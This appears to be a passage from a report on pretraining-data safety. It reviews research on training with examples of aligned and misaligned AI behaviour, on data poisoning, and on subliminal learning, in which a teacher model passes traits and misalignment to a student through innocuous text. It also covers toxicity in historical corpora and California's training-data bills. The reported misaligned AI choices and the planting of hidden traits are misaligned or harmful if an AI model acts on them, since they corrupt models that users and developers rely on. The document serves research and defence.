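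Much of the benefit remained after chat training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the baseline after chat training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

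The paper describes the loss of ability as minimal, and the average over seven tests fell only from 49% to 45%. But the score on PIQA, a test of practical problems, fell from 66% to 55%, which is more than the gap between the small Comma and FineWeb models on that test. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training reduced the PIQA loss to three points and kept most of the benefit. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

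A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. The good examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a related experiment on artificial tasks. Increasing the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from about a third to 100% raised the later spread of misalignment from 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but had little effect on the easiest.

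A licence rule changes this part of a corpus by accident. It excludes most modern science fiction but allows Wikipedia's plot summaries and any openly licensed safety papers, many of which describe deceptive AI in detail. Nobody appears to have tested Comma on these questions. The remedy would be awkward for a developer who uses only permitted text, because models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the good examples.

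### Were source records any use?

For both experiments, as for attribution, the researchers needed only a corpus that they could read and edit. They did not need to know who owned the text, so a published web crawl such as DCLM works as well as licensed text.

A document's source is a poor guide to whether it contains hazardous biology. Dropping a whole medical archive such as PubMed Central would remove ordinary medicine and still leave relevant passages in patents, encyclopaedias and web pages. More detailed records might work better. For example, patent offices give every patent a subject code, which could help an auditor decide where to look first. Nobody seems to have compared such records with a classifier on the same corpus. A good classifier would matter more for the science-heavy Comma mixture than for a web crawl, because a keyword list would probably flag far too many of its scientific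 papers.

Reading the text has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which few documents contain, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad answers. The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit this, because removing text about AI did change a tendency, but much less than adding good examples did.

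Makers of web corpora routinely use one kind of source record, the web address. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that drop every page from sites on a blocklist. These can remove a lot of pornography but don't deal with other offensive text. Research cited in the paper found that blocking pornography removes some writing that involves LGBTQ+ people or uses African American English.

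The best argument for a documented corpus is that outsiders can check it. Langlais and colleagues report that researchers found child sexual abuse material in the LAION image dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset in 2023 and released it again in 2024 after removing the suspected images. Outsiders could find the material because LAION had published its list of images, although it had no licence for most of them. If a company keeps its dataset secret, only its own staff can find such material.

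Publishing everything has a drawback when the data includes hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered pretraining data private as a precaution, presumably because a public record of what the filter removed would help people find that material.

### Planted text and hidden traits

Some harmful documents are planted deliberately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents needed to alter a model stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and public code sites accept contributions from almost anyone, so openly licensed sources are as exposed to poisoning as the rest of the web. Their edit histories help somewhat, because an auditor who has found one planted passage can look up what else the same account wrote.

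Training on text written by another model risks passing on that model's traits even when the text doesn't refer to them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

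Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and could have been chance for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

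A person or classifier reading those sentences would find nothing wrong with them. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the teacher model may still work. If a record named the model that generated each synthetic document, a developer could remove all of a model's text once someone found a problem with that model. An open licence on the text would not reveal the problem.

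Attribution methods are not yet a dependable substitute for documentation. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on numbers generated by teacher models with favourite animals, then used influence estimates to find the data responsible for passing on the preference. For a preference for dogs in one model, training on only the top-ranked tenth of tokens passed on as much of the preference as training on all of them. The ranking worked less well for elephants. In another model, ranking whole examples was almost useless for two of the three animals.

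Comparing the original teacher's output with that of teachers who prefer other animals usually worked better. But an auditor would have to build those other teachers, which is hard without knowing which model wrote the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that gradients computed on such data correlate with the trait's direction inside the teacher. Auditors might one day be able to use this correlation as a test. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists several other detection methods and one method that keeps a trait from showing in the output but doesn't stop a model from learning it.

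The danger to a pretraining corpus may be modest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining. It also depended on the standing instructions placed before each conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in its training and 12.9% without any, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

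Results on transfer between different kinds of model are mixed, so a student with a different origin from its teacher may be fairly safe. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through repeated generations of students and found that they mostly faded or held steady. However, Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is secret, so it is unclear how widely the LoRA explanation applies.

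The Common Pile excludes synthetic text for legal reasons, which also avoids most of this risk. The rule catches only text that someone has declared or recognised as synthetic. Anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into a forum under an open licence, and the record will name the person who posted it. MixtureVitae depends heavily on model-generated text, so a complete list of the models used would be more useful there.

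### Prejudice in old text

Text that is free to use can still be hateful. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained on pre-1918 writing, can reproduce the prejudices of that time. When given a period headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smallest model continued with a hostile stock character of the day, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The developers chose not to suppress such output because historians need a faithful model, but they advise against offering it to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future public releases of their models.

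Arnett and colleagues measured harmful text in Common Corpus. They took two million passages from 13 collections of old books and newspapers in nine languages and had Meta's Llama 3.1 rate each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above zero. Violence scores were higher, partly because the model flagged any description of a violent event. The researchers checked the ratings against very few human ones, so the percentages are rough.

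A toxicity classifier built for web text failed on this material. It gave high scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless words such as "army". Lists of forbidden words also do badly. One word common on such lists appeared often in old newspapers but always meant a female dog. Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon, on Llama's ratings. It is about 40 times faster than Llama, but its accuracy is only 70% to 75% when every score level counts equally.

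"Toxicity of the Commons" describes a process that keeps some of the text Celadon flags, because public-domain text is scarce and its historical character is part of its value. Passages with a low total score stay as they are. Llama writes warnings for mildly toxic passages and cleaned-up versions of the worst ones. This probably makes the corpus safer, but a rewritten passage is partly the work of a model trained on web text, so its original date and public-domain label no longer describe it properly.

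Dates and collection names help here because this kind of prejudice is concentrated in old text. Langlais and colleagues note that users can drop any collection they distrust. But dropping all the old newspapers would discard far more harmless text than harmful text, so most developers will still want to screen them with a classifier.

### Should developers have to list every work?

A safety auditor wants to search a corpus for a kind of content, while an author usually wants to know whether it contains a particular book. California's AB 2013 already requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 categories, including sources and intellectual property, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). It need not list individual works. xAI, the maker of Grok, is challenging the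 law, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

A second bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), would have gone much further. Under the version amended on 30 June, a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data, including for altered copies and excerpts, and list what it found. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, for which the owner could claim $1,000 or actual damages, whichever was greater. Before the owner could claim, the developer would get 30 days' notice to correct the violation.

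Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, defended it as a transparency measure. She told legislators in a hearing recorded by CalMatters that it doesn't set rules for how anyone may train a model or require developers to pay owners.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers California's AB 412 unworkable. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that the bill requires information that often doesn't exist. According to the copy of the article on Techdirt, the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and a software company can register its code without making it public. Mullin also expects the burden to entrench the largest companies. In a letter to legislators, EFF's Alajaji (2026) added that federal law may override the bill and that copyright owners can already sue.

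The June text weakens the first objection, because a developer would have to search only for works that an owner asked about. But the owner wouldn't have to supply a copy in a form suitable for training. A developer can't search for a program it has never seen, so EFF's point about unpublished code still applies.

The bill's exemptions would have favoured documented corpora. They covered models trained only on datasets that anyone can obtain free of charge, on works licensed for training, or on no registered works. A model trained only on the Common Pile would have qualified, as would one trained only on FineWeb's unlicensed pages if the developer disclosed the dataset. The bill would therefore have put more pressure on companies with secret datasets than on companies without licences. For safety purposes that is arguably the right target, since an outsider can search FineWeb for harmful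 text as easily as for a copyrighted novel.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The bill then stalled until the following year, when two Senate committees approved it. On 13 August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back from a full vote. The two-year session has since ended, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.
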